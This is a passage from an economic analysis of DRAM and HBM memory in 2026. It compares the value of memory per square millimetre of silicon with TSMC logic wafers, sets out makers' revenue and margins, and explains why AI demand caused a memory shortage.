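Another remark in the Micron talk provides a rough check. *Hot Chips ’26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) quotes Sreeramaneni describing a package with two GPUs, each about the largest size that can be printed and each with four 12-layer stacks. The memory has eight times the silicon area of the GPUs. If each GPU is 858 mm², the memory has about 13,700 mm² of silicon, or 143 mm² for each of the 96 DRAM dies, including a share of the base dies. If each die holds 24 gigabits, as in Nvidia's B300, the density is 0.168 Gb/mm². At that density, each gigabit takes 2.6 times as much silicon as in Kurnal's 1b DDR5, and losing 11% of the stacks raises the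 ratio to 2.9. Sreeramaneni called the picture a cartoon, so the close agreement with Micron's ratio of three is partly luck.

TrendForce's supply forecasts allow a second check. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) expected HBM to take 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 and provide 9% of the bits. Relative to all other DRAM, HBM then uses this many times as many wafers per bit:

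(22 / 9) ÷ (78 / 91) = 2.9

The same calculation gives 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for 2027. Other DRAM includes chips from older, less dense processes, so the factor relative to 1b DDR5 should be higher. A factor of three looks well supported, and four is possible for a new generation with poor yields, though there is less evidence for it.

### HBM's value per square millimetre

TrendForce put the average price of HBM in 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit and forecast $3.70 for 2027, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. Multiplying the price by Kurnal's density for 1b DDR5 and dividing by HBM's silicon factor gives the value per area:

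At three times the silicon: $1.67 × 0.436 / 3 = $0.24 per mm²

At four times: $1.67 × 0.436 / 4 = $0.18 per mm²

This calculation treats all HBM as if it came from 1b wafers and assumes the factor of three or four already includes HBM's extra losses. The table applies the same steps to other prices. The HBM3E forecast comes from TrendForce figures in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026), and the prices for HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E, come from 장.

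| Product | Price per gigabit | Value per mm², four times the silicon | Value per mm², three times the silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM, 2026 average | $1.67 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| HBM4, 2026, lowest price | $2.05 | $0.22 | $0.30 |
| HBM3E, 2027 forecast | $2.30–2.50 | $0.25–0.27 | $0.33–0.36 |
| All HBM, 2027 forecast | $3.70 | $0.40 | $0.54 |
| HBM4, 2027 forecast | $3.00–5.50 | $0.33–0.60 | $0.44–0.80 |
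| HBM4E, lowest price under discussion | $5.00 | $0.55 | $0.73 |

At the September contract price, 1b DDR5 was worth $1.31 per square millimetre, five to seven times the HBM average. HBM was also cheaper per gigabit, at $1.67 compared with $3.00, although it is much harder to make. HBM's 2026 average value is also below the $0.283 per square millimetre of a $20,000 N3 wafer.

At $1.67 per gigabit, HBM was worth $0.27 per square millimetre using the density of SK hynix's HBM3 die (0.16 Gb/mm²), or $0.28 using the density estimated from Micron's package. Both figures exclude losses, so HBM's value was about equal to the N3 price before losses and lower after them. HBM would have beaten N3 only if it needed less than 2.6 times as much silicon per gigabit as 1b DDR5. It would have beaten N2 only below 1.7 times, which is lower than even the 1.85 for HBM3 dies without a base die or any losses.

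These values overstate what the DRAM in HBM earns in one respect, because the price of HBM also covers the base die and the stacking. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that 8-layer HBM is likely to cost about 10–20% more per gigabit than 12-layer HBM, because the base die's cost is spread over less memory. If fixed costs per stack explain the whole difference, they make up 20–40% of the price of a 12-layer stack. The DRAM layers alone would then have earned $0.11 to $0.19 per square millimetre in 2026.

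### Prices negotiated a year ahead

HBM was a better business than DDR5 until 2025. In the second quarter of that year, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per gigabit as DDR5, according to TrendForce. Even if HBM3E needed four times as much silicon per gigabit, a wafer of it would have brought in at least as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. If it needed three times as much, the wafer would have brought in over a third more.

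Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, before the shortage. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that buyers were in the stronger position and that the first prices they negotiated for HBM3E were well below those of 2025. Cloud companies then began building more AI servers than expected and stocking up on DDR5. Makers could raise DDR5 prices every quarter, but HBM prices followed the annual agreements. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) also attributes the low HBM prices to a new supplier entering the market.

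The makers reopened some of the cheapest HBM contracts late in 2025, but TrendForce expected only a slight increase in HBM3E prices for 2026. Forecasts for ordinary DRAM were also far too low. In January 2026, analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expected Samsung's ordinary DRAM to average $0.79 per gigabit that year, up from $0.36. By the end of March, the contract price of DDR5 was probably about twice that forecast.

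DDR5 becomes a more valuable use of a wafer than HBM once its price per gigabit exceeds a quarter to a third of HBM's. Epoch AI used an HBM price of $15 per gigabyte for Nvidia's B200, which puts the threshold between $0.47 and $0.63 per gigabit. TrendForce's *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher; 2026 Profits Will Surpass HBM3e*, from autumn 2025, gives a DDR5 price of $0.65 per gigabit, so on these figures DDR5 was already the slightly more valuable use.

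TrendForce estimated from die sizes, yields and prices that revenue from an HBM wafer fell below that from a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules in the first quarter of 2026, and that HBM also became less profitable than the DDR5 that quarter. The difference of a few months between estimates is unsurprising, since HBM prices varied between makers and customers.

By August 2026 the average HBM price per bit was lower than the DDR5 contract price. Tom's Hardware still wrote that month that HBM sold for about five times as much per bit as DDR5, which matches the four to five times TrendForce gave for the period before the shortage.

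### Did makers switch back to DDR5?

TrendForce reported in December 2025 that some suppliers were moving capacity to DDR5. The most specific account is TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules*, which cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that Samsung would free about 80,000 wafers a month for DDR5 server modules. A 64-gigabyte module sold for $450 at a gross margin above 75%. Samsung had the most to gain from switching because it had reportedly been cutting its HBM prices to win customers from SK hynix and Micron.

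HBM kept expanding despite Samsung's reported move of wafers to DDR5. TrendForce expected HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% a year later. TrendForce forecasts in Sean's article also have Samsung's capacity for adding TSVs growing from 180,000 to 280,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If Samsung did move wafers to DDR5, it was more likely delaying its HBM expansion than cutting back on HBM.

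DDR5 is worth at least five times as much per square millimetre as HBM. One reason makers did not move far more wafers from HBM to DDR5 is that additional DDR5 would lower the price of all the DDR5 they sell. If the three makers together moved a tenth of their HBM wafers, their output of other DRAM would rise by 2.8%. If all their other DRAM earned as much per wafer as 1b DDR5 does at contract prices, they would lose money on the switch once the price fell by more than about 2.3%. A fall of that size is quite plausible in a market where buyers accept steep increases to secure supply.

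The calculation is more tempting for a single maker, because its competitors bear part of the price fall. But a maker that left Nvidia short of HBM would risk its place as a supplier for later generations. It could also reduce demand for its other products, since an AI server without HBM has no use for DDR5 either. TrendForce similarly describes HBM as a driver of demand for server memory and other DRAM.

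### The 2027 negotiations

Because HBM makers could produce DDR5 instead, they had a strong argument when talks on 2027 supply began in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce expected them to divide their wafers between the two products according to the HBM prices buyers would accept. The talks were still stalled in August, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), with Samsung and Micron seeking steeper price increases than SK hynix.

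By early October the talks were nearly over. 권 reports an estimate by Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, that Samsung's HBM4 contracts were coming in at around $4 per gigabit, with some in the high $4s. SK hynix had reportedly reopened talks with some customers and raised the price of part of its HBM4 to just over $3. Neither company has confirmed these prices. 권 explains the increases by noting that HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same production capacity, so HBM has to earn more when ordinary DRAM does.

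Forecasts of the rise in HBM contract prices for 2027 still vary widely. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gave a range of 70–140%. The same day, TrendForce (2026) cited a UBS forecast of about 79% and other analysts' forecasts of more than 50%. TrendForce's later figure of 122% is near the top of the range. With a 79% increase, HBM would average $2.99 per gigabit and earn $0.33 to $0.43 per square millimetre, instead of the $0.40 to $0.54 in the table.

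Little of the forecast increase comes from customers moving to more expensive products. Sean puts HBM4 at 31% of shipments in 2026 and 51% in 2027. If HBM4 sold for $2.05 in 2026, the rest averaged about $1.50, and the change in shares alone would raise the overall average by 7%, to $1.78.

Buyers have responded by trying to use less HBM per processor. Nvidia originally designed Rubin Ultra, a coming AI processor, with 12-layer stacks of HBM4E. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since also been considering 8-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4. An 8-layer stack costs more per gigabit but less in total, and it lets the same number of DRAM dies equip more processors. Nvidia has also committed to multi-year memory purchases. According to Sean, these were the main reason its supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months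 to the end of October.

At $3.70 per gigabit, HBM would be worth roughly as much per square millimetre as a $30,000 N2 wafer. If TSMC's N2 wafer price reached $42,800, the upper limit for 2027, N2 would again be worth more, at $0.61 per square millimetre.

HBM would also remain worth much less per square millimetre than DDR5, which was worth $1.39 at November's contract price. To match that, HBM would have to sell for $9.56 to $12.75 per gigabit, at least about twice the lowest price under discussion for HBM4E. At $3.70 per gigabit, HBM would match DDR5 only if the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell from $51 to between $15 and $20. TrendForce does not expect ordinary DRAM to get cheaper in 2027, and the quarterly increases that 장 reports add up to between 8% and 31% over the year.

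## What Micron, SK hynix, Samsung and TSMC earn per wafer

Company revenue provides a check on Kurnal's chart because it reflects what customers paid. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers earned average revenue of roughly $33,000 per wafer. That is a little more than Kurnal's $30,000 for an N2 wafer and about three times TSMC's average revenue per wafer. The DRAM figure could be anywhere from $27,000 to $44,000 because memory makers do not publish how many wafers they process.

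### Revenue, price and volume

The research firm Counterpoint put global DRAM revenue at just under $200 billion for the quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments, measured in gigabits, rose only about 4%. An increase of 369% multiplies revenue by 4.69, so the average price per gigabit rose by a factor of:

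4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.51

At the previous year's prices, revenue would have grown from about $43 billion to $44 billion. Higher prices account for the other $155 billion or so.

The starting revenue figure looks sound. TrendForce's estimate for the third quarter of 2025, reported in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), is $41.4 billion, within 3% of the figure implied by Counterpoint's growth rate. The 4% growth in shipments is less certain, because it may be measured from the previous quarter rather than the previous year. Even if shipments had grown by a generous 20% over the year, the average price would have risen 3.9-fold.

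### How many wafers?

At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, revenue of $200 billion means the industry sold about 105 billion gigabits. Dividing this by the gigabits on a typical wafer gives the number of wafers.

At a 90% yield, a 1b DDR5 wafer holds about 26,100 gigabits, based on the earlier estimate of 1,634 working 16-gigabit chips. An HBM wafer holds about a third of that. TrendForce's forecasts imply that HBM took around 20% of DRAM wafers in the third quarter. If all the other wafers were 1b, the average wafer would hold 22,700 gigabits and the industry would have needed 4.6 million wafers. If the others had only the 1z density, the average wafer would hold 14,800 gigabits and the industry would have needed 7.1 million.

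The real mix lies between these cases, with some production on even older processes. The table uses a slightly wider range, with a central estimate of 6 million wafers, or 2 million a month.

| DRAM wafers in the quarter | Revenue per wafer | Revenue per mm² | Ratio to N3 | Ratio to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | $44,400 | $0.63 | 2.22 | 1.48 |
| 6 million | $33,300 | $0.47 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
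| 7.5 million | $26,700 | $0.38 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

The average DRAM wafer earned more than a $20,000 N3 wafer across the whole range. The comparison with N2 is close and uncertain. DRAM earned more per wafer than N2 if makers processed fewer than 6.7 million DRAM wafers in the quarter, or 2.2 million a month.

This calculation only partly checks Kurnal's chart, because the wafer count depends on the chart's densities. If the real densities are lower, makers needed more wafers and earned less on each. The calculation does test the price, and it includes the HBM, older processes and faulty dies that the chart leaves out. Even with those included, DRAM makers earned about as much per wafer, on average, as TSMC earned per wafer on its most expensive process in volume production.

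### An average price well below the contract price

Counterpoint's $1.90 is surprisingly low. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averaged $46.50 in the same quarter, or $2.91 per gigabit, and DDR4 cost even more per gigabit.

HBM explains very little of the gap. TrendForce expected it to supply 9% of the bits by the end of 2026, at an average of $1.67 per gigabit. Taking it out of the total raises the price of the remaining DRAM only slightly:

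(1.90 − 0.09 × 1.67) ÷ 0.91 = $1.92 per gigabit

Ordinary DRAM therefore sold for about a third less than the published DDR5 contract price. Likely reasons include long-term agreements with price caps, phone memory, and deliveries at prices that makers had agreed months earlier. Counterpoint and DRAMeXchange may also measure different things, but TechRadar quotes another Counterpoint analyst, MS Hwang, who also put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit in late October.

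That weakens the case for a ratio of 3 between 1b DRAM and N2. At $1.92 per gigabit, 1b silicon is worth $0.84 per square millimetre by Kurnal's method, or 1.97 times the N2 figure. After edge losses and a 90% yield, the wafer brings in about $50,200, or 1.67 times as much as an N2 wafer. A maker selling 1b DDR5 mainly at current contract prices would earn more, but the industry evidently did not sell most of its memory at those prices.

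The makers' market shares fit the earlier finding that HBM now earns less per wafer than DDR5. SK hynix, which led in HBM, fell from 39% to 26% of DRAM revenue in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung took first place with 39%, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. SK hynix's revenue still more than tripled over that year. In the third quarter, HBM revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier, but HBM's share of all DRAM revenue fell because other memory prices rose faster.

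### TSMC's average wafer

TSMC does publish its shipments. It converts smaller wafers into their 300 mm equivalent, so one can divide its revenue by a known area. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives 4.085 million wafers for the third quarter of 2025, and TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.10 billion for that quarter:

$33.10 billion ÷ 4.085 million = $8,100 per wafer, or $0.115 per mm²

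TSMC shipped 3.961 million wafers in the fourth quarter. heise online's *Chip manufacturing* gives its revenue for the quarter as $33.7 billion, which works out to about $8,500 per wafer.

TSMC's revenue reached $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). Wafer shipments for that quarter have to be estimated. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026) shows shipments growing 21% in the 12 months to March. If third-quarter shipments were 0% to 20% higher than a year earlier, TSMC earned $9,500 to $11,400 per wafer, or $0.13 to $0.16 per square millimetre.

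This average is far below $30,000 because most of TSMC's wafers come from older, cheaper processes. N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue and N3 33%. At Kurnal's prices, those shares correspond to about 125,000 N2 wafers and 770,000 N3 wafers, together a fifth of all shipments if the total was 4.5 million. The other wafers would have averaged about $7,600. This figure is slightly too high because TSMC's total revenue also includes packaging and other services.

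If DRAM makers also processed about 6 million wafers in the third quarter of 2025, they earned an average of $6,900 per wafer, less than TSMC's $8,100. A year later they earned about three times as much per wafer as TSMC.

### Margins

The table gives margins for whole companies, so the three memory makers' figures include flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and Samsung's also include phones and many other products. Operating margin deducts research, sales and administration costs, which gross margin does not.

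| Company | Latest quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | To 3 September 2026 | $54.23 billion | 87.0% | 80.7% |
| SK hynix | July–September 2026 | 104.6 trillion won ($78.8 billion) | – | 80% |
| Samsung, all businesses | July–September 2026, preliminary | 195 trillion won ($147 billion) | – | 55% |
| TSMC | July–September 2026 | $46.72 billion | 66.4% | 58.7% |

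Micron's operating margin comes from 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). The won figures come from SK hynix (2026) and 권's *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (2026). The dollar amounts use the exchange rate in Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026).

Micron and SK hynix have almost the same operating margin although they sell different mixes of memory, so Micron's 87% gross margin is unlikely to result only from its particular product mix. Samsung's 55% operating margin is a much poorer guide to memory profits because it covers the whole company. Samsung's 38% share of DRAM revenue was worth about $76 billion, roughly half of its sales, and its phone and network division made a loss. Its operating profit of about $81 billion was larger than its DRAM revenue, so other products, presumably flash above all, must have contributed a good part of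 it.

Micron's most profitable unit by margin sells memory for phones and PCs. It had an operating margin of 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, although it was the only unit that shipped less memory than in the previous quarter. The cloud unit, which includes Micron's HBM, had the lowest margin, at 76%. Micron expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow in 2027 as HBM prices rise.

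Most of the extra revenue became operating profit. Micron's quarterly revenue rose by $42.9 billion in a year and its operating profit by $40.1 billion, or 93% of the increase. The share was about 90% at SK hynix. At TSMC it was 78%, which is high for a company that was also shipping more wafers and starting up a new process.

Advance payments from memory buyers do not count as revenue until the memory ships. Micron's long-term contract liabilities, which include such payments, grew by $12.3 billion during the quarter, as Sean calculated from its accounts.

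### What a DRAM wafer costs to make

Micron's cost of goods sold was $7.18 billion, or 13% of its revenue. If the same percentage applies to the whole industry, the average DRAM wafer costs:

$33,300 × 0.13 = $4,300

The result ranges from $3,500 to $5,800 across the wafer counts above. The cost covers wafer processing, packaging and testing, and is about 6 cents per square millimetre.

Micron's percentage covers flash as well as DRAM. In the previous quarter, DRAM brought in $31.3 billion of Micron's $41.5 billion in revenue, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if flash cost nothing to make and DRAM's share of revenue stayed the same, the DRAM wafer would cost only about $5,700 to make. The estimate would be further off if other makers had much higher costs than Micron. That is possible for smaller companies on older processes, but less likely for SK hynix, given its operating margin.

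The average DRAM wafer cost of $4,300, spread over 1,634 working chips, comes to about $2.60 per 16-gigabit DDR5 chip. A 1b wafer may well cost more than the average, but the figure is reasonable. In August 2023, near the bottom of the last slump, PC modules sold for the equivalent of $3.83 per chip.

Production costs have barely changed during the boom. They can be calculated from the revenue and gross margins that Micron (2026) reports for its business units. The next table combines all four units except cloud memory.

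| Quarter to | Revenue | Production cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $5.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 28% |
| February 2026 | $16.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 75% |
| May 2026 | $27.7 billion | $4.0 billion | 86% |

Revenue rose 72% between February and May 2026 while costs stayed the same. S&P Global reports that Micron's average DRAM price rose by a little over 60% in that quarter. Changes in the mix of products sold could hide some changes in the cost of individual products, but higher production costs did not cause the rise in memory prices.

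### Revenue per area and profit per area

An N2 wafer costs much more to make than a DRAM wafer, so a similar price leaves TSMC with less profit. TSMC does not publish margins for individual processes, so the table applies the company-wide gross margin of 66.4% to Kurnal's wafer prices. For the average DRAM wafer, it uses Micron's gross margin of 87%. The TSMC average assumes shipments of 4.5 million wafers.

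| Wafer | Revenue | Production cost | Gross profit | Gross profit per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average DRAM | $33,300 | $4,300 | $29,000 | $0.41 |
| N2 | $30,000 | $10,100 | $19,900 | $0.28 |
| N3 | $20,000 | $6,700 | $13,300 | $0.19 |
| Average TSMC | $10,400 | $3,500 | $6,900 | $0.10 |

The estimate of N2 profit is probably too high. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points from the previous quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips. N2 must therefore have had a lower margin than the rest of TSMC's output. TSMC expects a margin of 65–67% in the fourth quarter (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026), so N2 and new factories abroad have reduced it only slightly so far.

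DRAM's lead is clearer in profit than in revenue. With 7.5 million DRAM wafers in the quarter, the average one brought in $3,300 less revenue than an N2 wafer but $3,300 more gross profit. Gross profit per wafer would have been equal if the industry had processed 8.7 million DRAM wafers. DRAM still leads after research and other operating expenses, which take about six percentage points off Micron's margin and nearly eight off TSMC's.

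Profit better measures what a company gains from a square millimetre of silicon it already has the equipment to make, while revenue is closer to what buyers pay for it. From the central estimate, a 10% fall in memory prices would bring the average DRAM wafer's revenue down to that of an N2 wafer, but its gross profit would match N2's only after a 27% fall. After that, DRAM profits would keep falling quickly, because the wafer would still cost $4,300 to make. A year earlier, Micron's operating margin was 32.3% and TSMC's was 50.6%.

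## Why AI demand raised prices and new supply is slow

DRAM prices rose 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 because AI companies wanted far more memory, makers could ship only about 4% more, and buyers outbid one another. High revenue per square millimetre gives makers a reason to build fabs, but fabs take years to open, and several earlier booms ended in gluts.

### From AI servers to a general shortage

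AI servers need HBM for their AI processors and ordinary DRAM for their CPUs. Nvidia's GB200 board, for example, has 384 gigabytes of HBM for its two B200 processors and 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM, for its CPU. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis from the investment firm Contrary, estimates that the memory on one board takes up about half a wafer. The capacities per wafer used earlier give the same result, with about 0.35 of a wafer for the HBM and 0.15 for the LPDDR5X. Half a wafer of ordinary DRAM would supply about 135 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

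Demand then spread beyond AI servers. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that cloud companies shifted from training language models to running them for users, which led them to build more general-purpose servers. Their extra orders had been mainly for HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules, but they now ordered server modules of many sizes and so competed with every other buyer of DDR5.

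The growth of HBM reduced the supply of DDR5, because HBM uses about three times more silicon per gigabit than DDR5. TrendForce expected HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 18% to 22% during 2026. That would leave 78 of every 100 wafers for other DRAM instead of 82, a loss of 4.9%. Makers could offset the loss with more wafers and denser processes, but this would use up growth that would otherwise have gone to DDR5.

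Inventories covered the gap for a few months. According to Burch, companies had cut their safety stocks in the summer of 2025 because of uncertainty over tariffs. DRAM inventories then fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July to three weeks in early December. By February 2026, cloud companies, server makers and PC makers were short of DRAM, and TrendForce forecast in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) that PC memory prices would at least double within a quarter.

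Makers of consumer devices have lost out to AI buyers. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) quotes a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026 and that the average phone would cost 27.6% more. Memory may not explain all of the forecast decline, but Apple and Microsoft both blamed it when they raised their prices.

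### A worked example

Suppose makers sell 100 units of memory at $1 each. AI then increases demand to 125 units at that price, but makers can raise output only to 104. The price rises until buyers give up the other 21 units.

How far the price rises depends on how easily buyers can do without memory. If they buy 10% less each time the price doubles, they would take 112.5 units at $2 and about 101 at $4. Demand would match the available 104 units at $3.35, so a 25% increase in demand would more than triple the price. The table shows what would happen if makers could produce more.

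| Units makers can produce | Price at which buyers want that many |
|---|---|
| 104 | $3.35 |
| 110 | $2.32 |
| 115 | $1.73 |
| 120 | $1.31 |
| 125 | $1.00 |

Small changes in output change the price a lot. Six more units lower it by about a dollar, and a 4.9% loss of output, like the one from HBM's growing share of wafers, would raise it by 39% if nothing offset the loss.

On the same assumption, demand at the old price would have to grow by only about 31% to produce the actual 4.5-fold price rise. If buyers instead cut their purchases by 20% each time the price doubled, demand would have to grow by 69%. How much buyers actually cut back is unknown, but it must be little in the short run, because a cloud company that has already paid for processors and a building would lose more by leaving them idle than by overpaying for DDR5. Over a few years, buyers can adapt, for instance by designing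 phones with less memory or using shorter HBM stacks.

### What cloud companies spend on memory

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted in August that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash together would make up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The next table applies these percentages to an index where total spending in 2025 is 100.

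| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Memory would take more than the entire increase in spending in 2027, so spending on everything else, including buildings, power and logic chips, would fall by 9%. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid construction other forecasts assume. SK hynix expects the electrical capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*). The 68% is therefore probably too high. Morgan Stanley put memory at just over half of $1.2 trillion in cloud spending for 2027, according to a headline summary on the page of 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

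These figures are also poor evidence that spending caused the price rise, because TrendForce attributes some of the growth in capital spending to higher memory prices. The figures do show how little cloud companies cut back when memory became several times more expensive.

Cancelled orders are better evidence that other buyers were still waiting for DRAM at several times its price a year earlier. Late in 2026 some Chinese cloud companies reduced their planned purchases of server DRAM and flash drives. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), which draws on TrendForce's reports, says that North American companies took up much of the DRAM but not enough of the flash to fill the gap. TrendForce expects flash prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, while DRAM prices keep rising.

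### Long-term agreements

Large buyers have responded by reserving memory years ahead. SK hynix has agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Prices can move within a range set in each contract, and customers pay deposits. 董 reports that the company described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, counting demand still under negotiation.

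According to Burke and colleagues, Samsung has completed agreements with its five largest data-centre customers and plans to commit 60–70% of its capacity through such agreements. Micron's 16 agreements cover only 20% of its DRAM, but it expects such contracts to eventually bring in about half of its revenue or more.

The agreements do not reduce the total amount of memory, but they push the shortage onto buyers without an agreement. If 60% of output goes to customers with guaranteed quantities, a 5% drop in output leaves everyone else with 12.5% less. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Since total production is growing, this forecast probably describes supply to buyers without agreements, such as the companies that make memory sticks.

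Burke and colleagues accuse the makers of using long-term agreements to eliminate the low point of the price cycle, when consumers could buy memory cheaply. Samsung does say it wants more stability than the old cycle allowed. But guaranteed sales and deposits also make building a fab less risky, which should eventually increase supply. The contracts also might not survive a slump. Makers reopened some of their cheapest HBM contracts when prices rose in late 2025, and customers could try the same when prices fall.

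### Hoarding

Burch suggests that OpenAI may be buying more memory than it needs. According to reports in October 2025, the company planned to take 900,000 wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix, up to 40% of world DRAM output. That would be 10.8 million wafers a year, while Burch estimates that OpenAI's whole 10-gigawatt Stargate project needs about 3 million. Burch suggests, explicitly as a hypothetical, that OpenAI wants to stop people from running AI models on their own devices.

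The arithmetic does not support such a strong suspicion. Burch's inputs, 3 million boards at half a wafer each, give 1.5 million wafers, which would make the apparent excess even larger. But the 10.8 million figure assumes 900,000 wafers a month. The South Korean presidential adviser Kim Yong-beom said only that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029. If that is the total for the year, it is less than the project needs. In any case, wafers for delivery in 2029 did not deplete stocks in 2025, although the announcement may have frightened other companies into ordering early.

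Panic orders of that kind are a more credible cause. According to Patel and colleagues, buyers ordered the same memory two or three times over during the pandemic, and makers could not tell how much buyers needed. SK hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but those requests may also overstate what customers need.

### Low investment and deliberate restraint

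Makers had become cautious about new fabs well before the AI boom. Patel and colleagues write that after the 2018–2019 slump, makers preferred to upgrade existing fabs, even while prices were rising during the pandemic. The 2023 slump gave them little reason to start building new ones. Because a fab takes years to build, some of the capacity missing in 2026 would have had to be started in 2023. Weak investment therefore left makers with little room to raise output when AI increased demand.

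DRAM makers are suspected of deliberately limiting output because three companies dominate the market, and they have more to lose from a price fall than smaller makers would. In the worked example, 1% more output lowers the price by 6.3%. If a maker with a third of the market expanded by 3%, total output would rise by 1% and the maker's revenue would fall by 3.5%. If one of 20 equal makers expanded by 3%, its revenue would rise by 2%. Patel and colleagues count about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s and three or four now. Limiting output can therefore pay without any agreement between competitors, at least until a rival expands.

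SK hynix's spending is consistent with some restraint. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company will invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion, and return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of the cash for shareholders comes from a one-off gain on its stake in the flash maker Kioxia. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the 40 trillion won will be about 12% of the year's revenue. During the mid-1990s boom, capital spending across the chip industry at one point exceeded 30% of the value of production. Today's high prices lower SK hynix's percentage by inflating its revenue, but the company could still afford to spend more.

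The company replies that more investment and more fabs do not necessarily mean more supply. It told analysts, 董 reports, that HBM takes more resources to make and that finer processes now add less memory per wafer than they used to. This is true, and it explains why a given investment adds less supply than before, but not how much a company chooses to invest. However, a maker worried about a glut would also invest cautiously, so low spending does not prove that makers are trying to keep prices high. Low spending has probably prolonged the shortage, but the evidence that it started the shortage is weak.

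### Why high revenue per area has not brought more wafers

A maker that decides to build a fab today needs a building, a cleanroom, hundreds of machines and then months of adjustments before most of the dies work. It will sell its first chips at the prices of that time, not today's. The September ratio of DRAM to N2 is therefore a poor guide to whether a new fab will be profitable, which depends on the average price over the many years the fab will operate.

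SK hynix's new capacity is due to arrive in stages. Its M15X fab in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Burch says a far larger project, evidently the company's cluster in Yongin, will open in February 2027, and 董 also expects the first fab there to increase production during 2027. A plant in Indiana, where construction began in August 2026, should become an important American base for HBM by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

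The company is also keeping the option of slowing down. It is bringing forward construction of the building shells at Yongin and at M17, another fab in Cheongju. But it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. An empty shell produces no chips, but it lets the company add capacity sooner if demand holds up, and it costs far less than an equipped fab if demand collapses.

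Slow progress in density means that the industry needs many more wafers than it once would have. SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027. At the past decade's average density growth of 7% a year, meeting that would require:

1.25 ÷ 1.07 = 1.17

That is 17% more wafers, or about 340,000 a month if the industry processes 2 million now. Burch puts SK hynix's capacity at about 620,000 a month. When density was growing 58% a year, makers could have met the same demand with fewer wafers than before.

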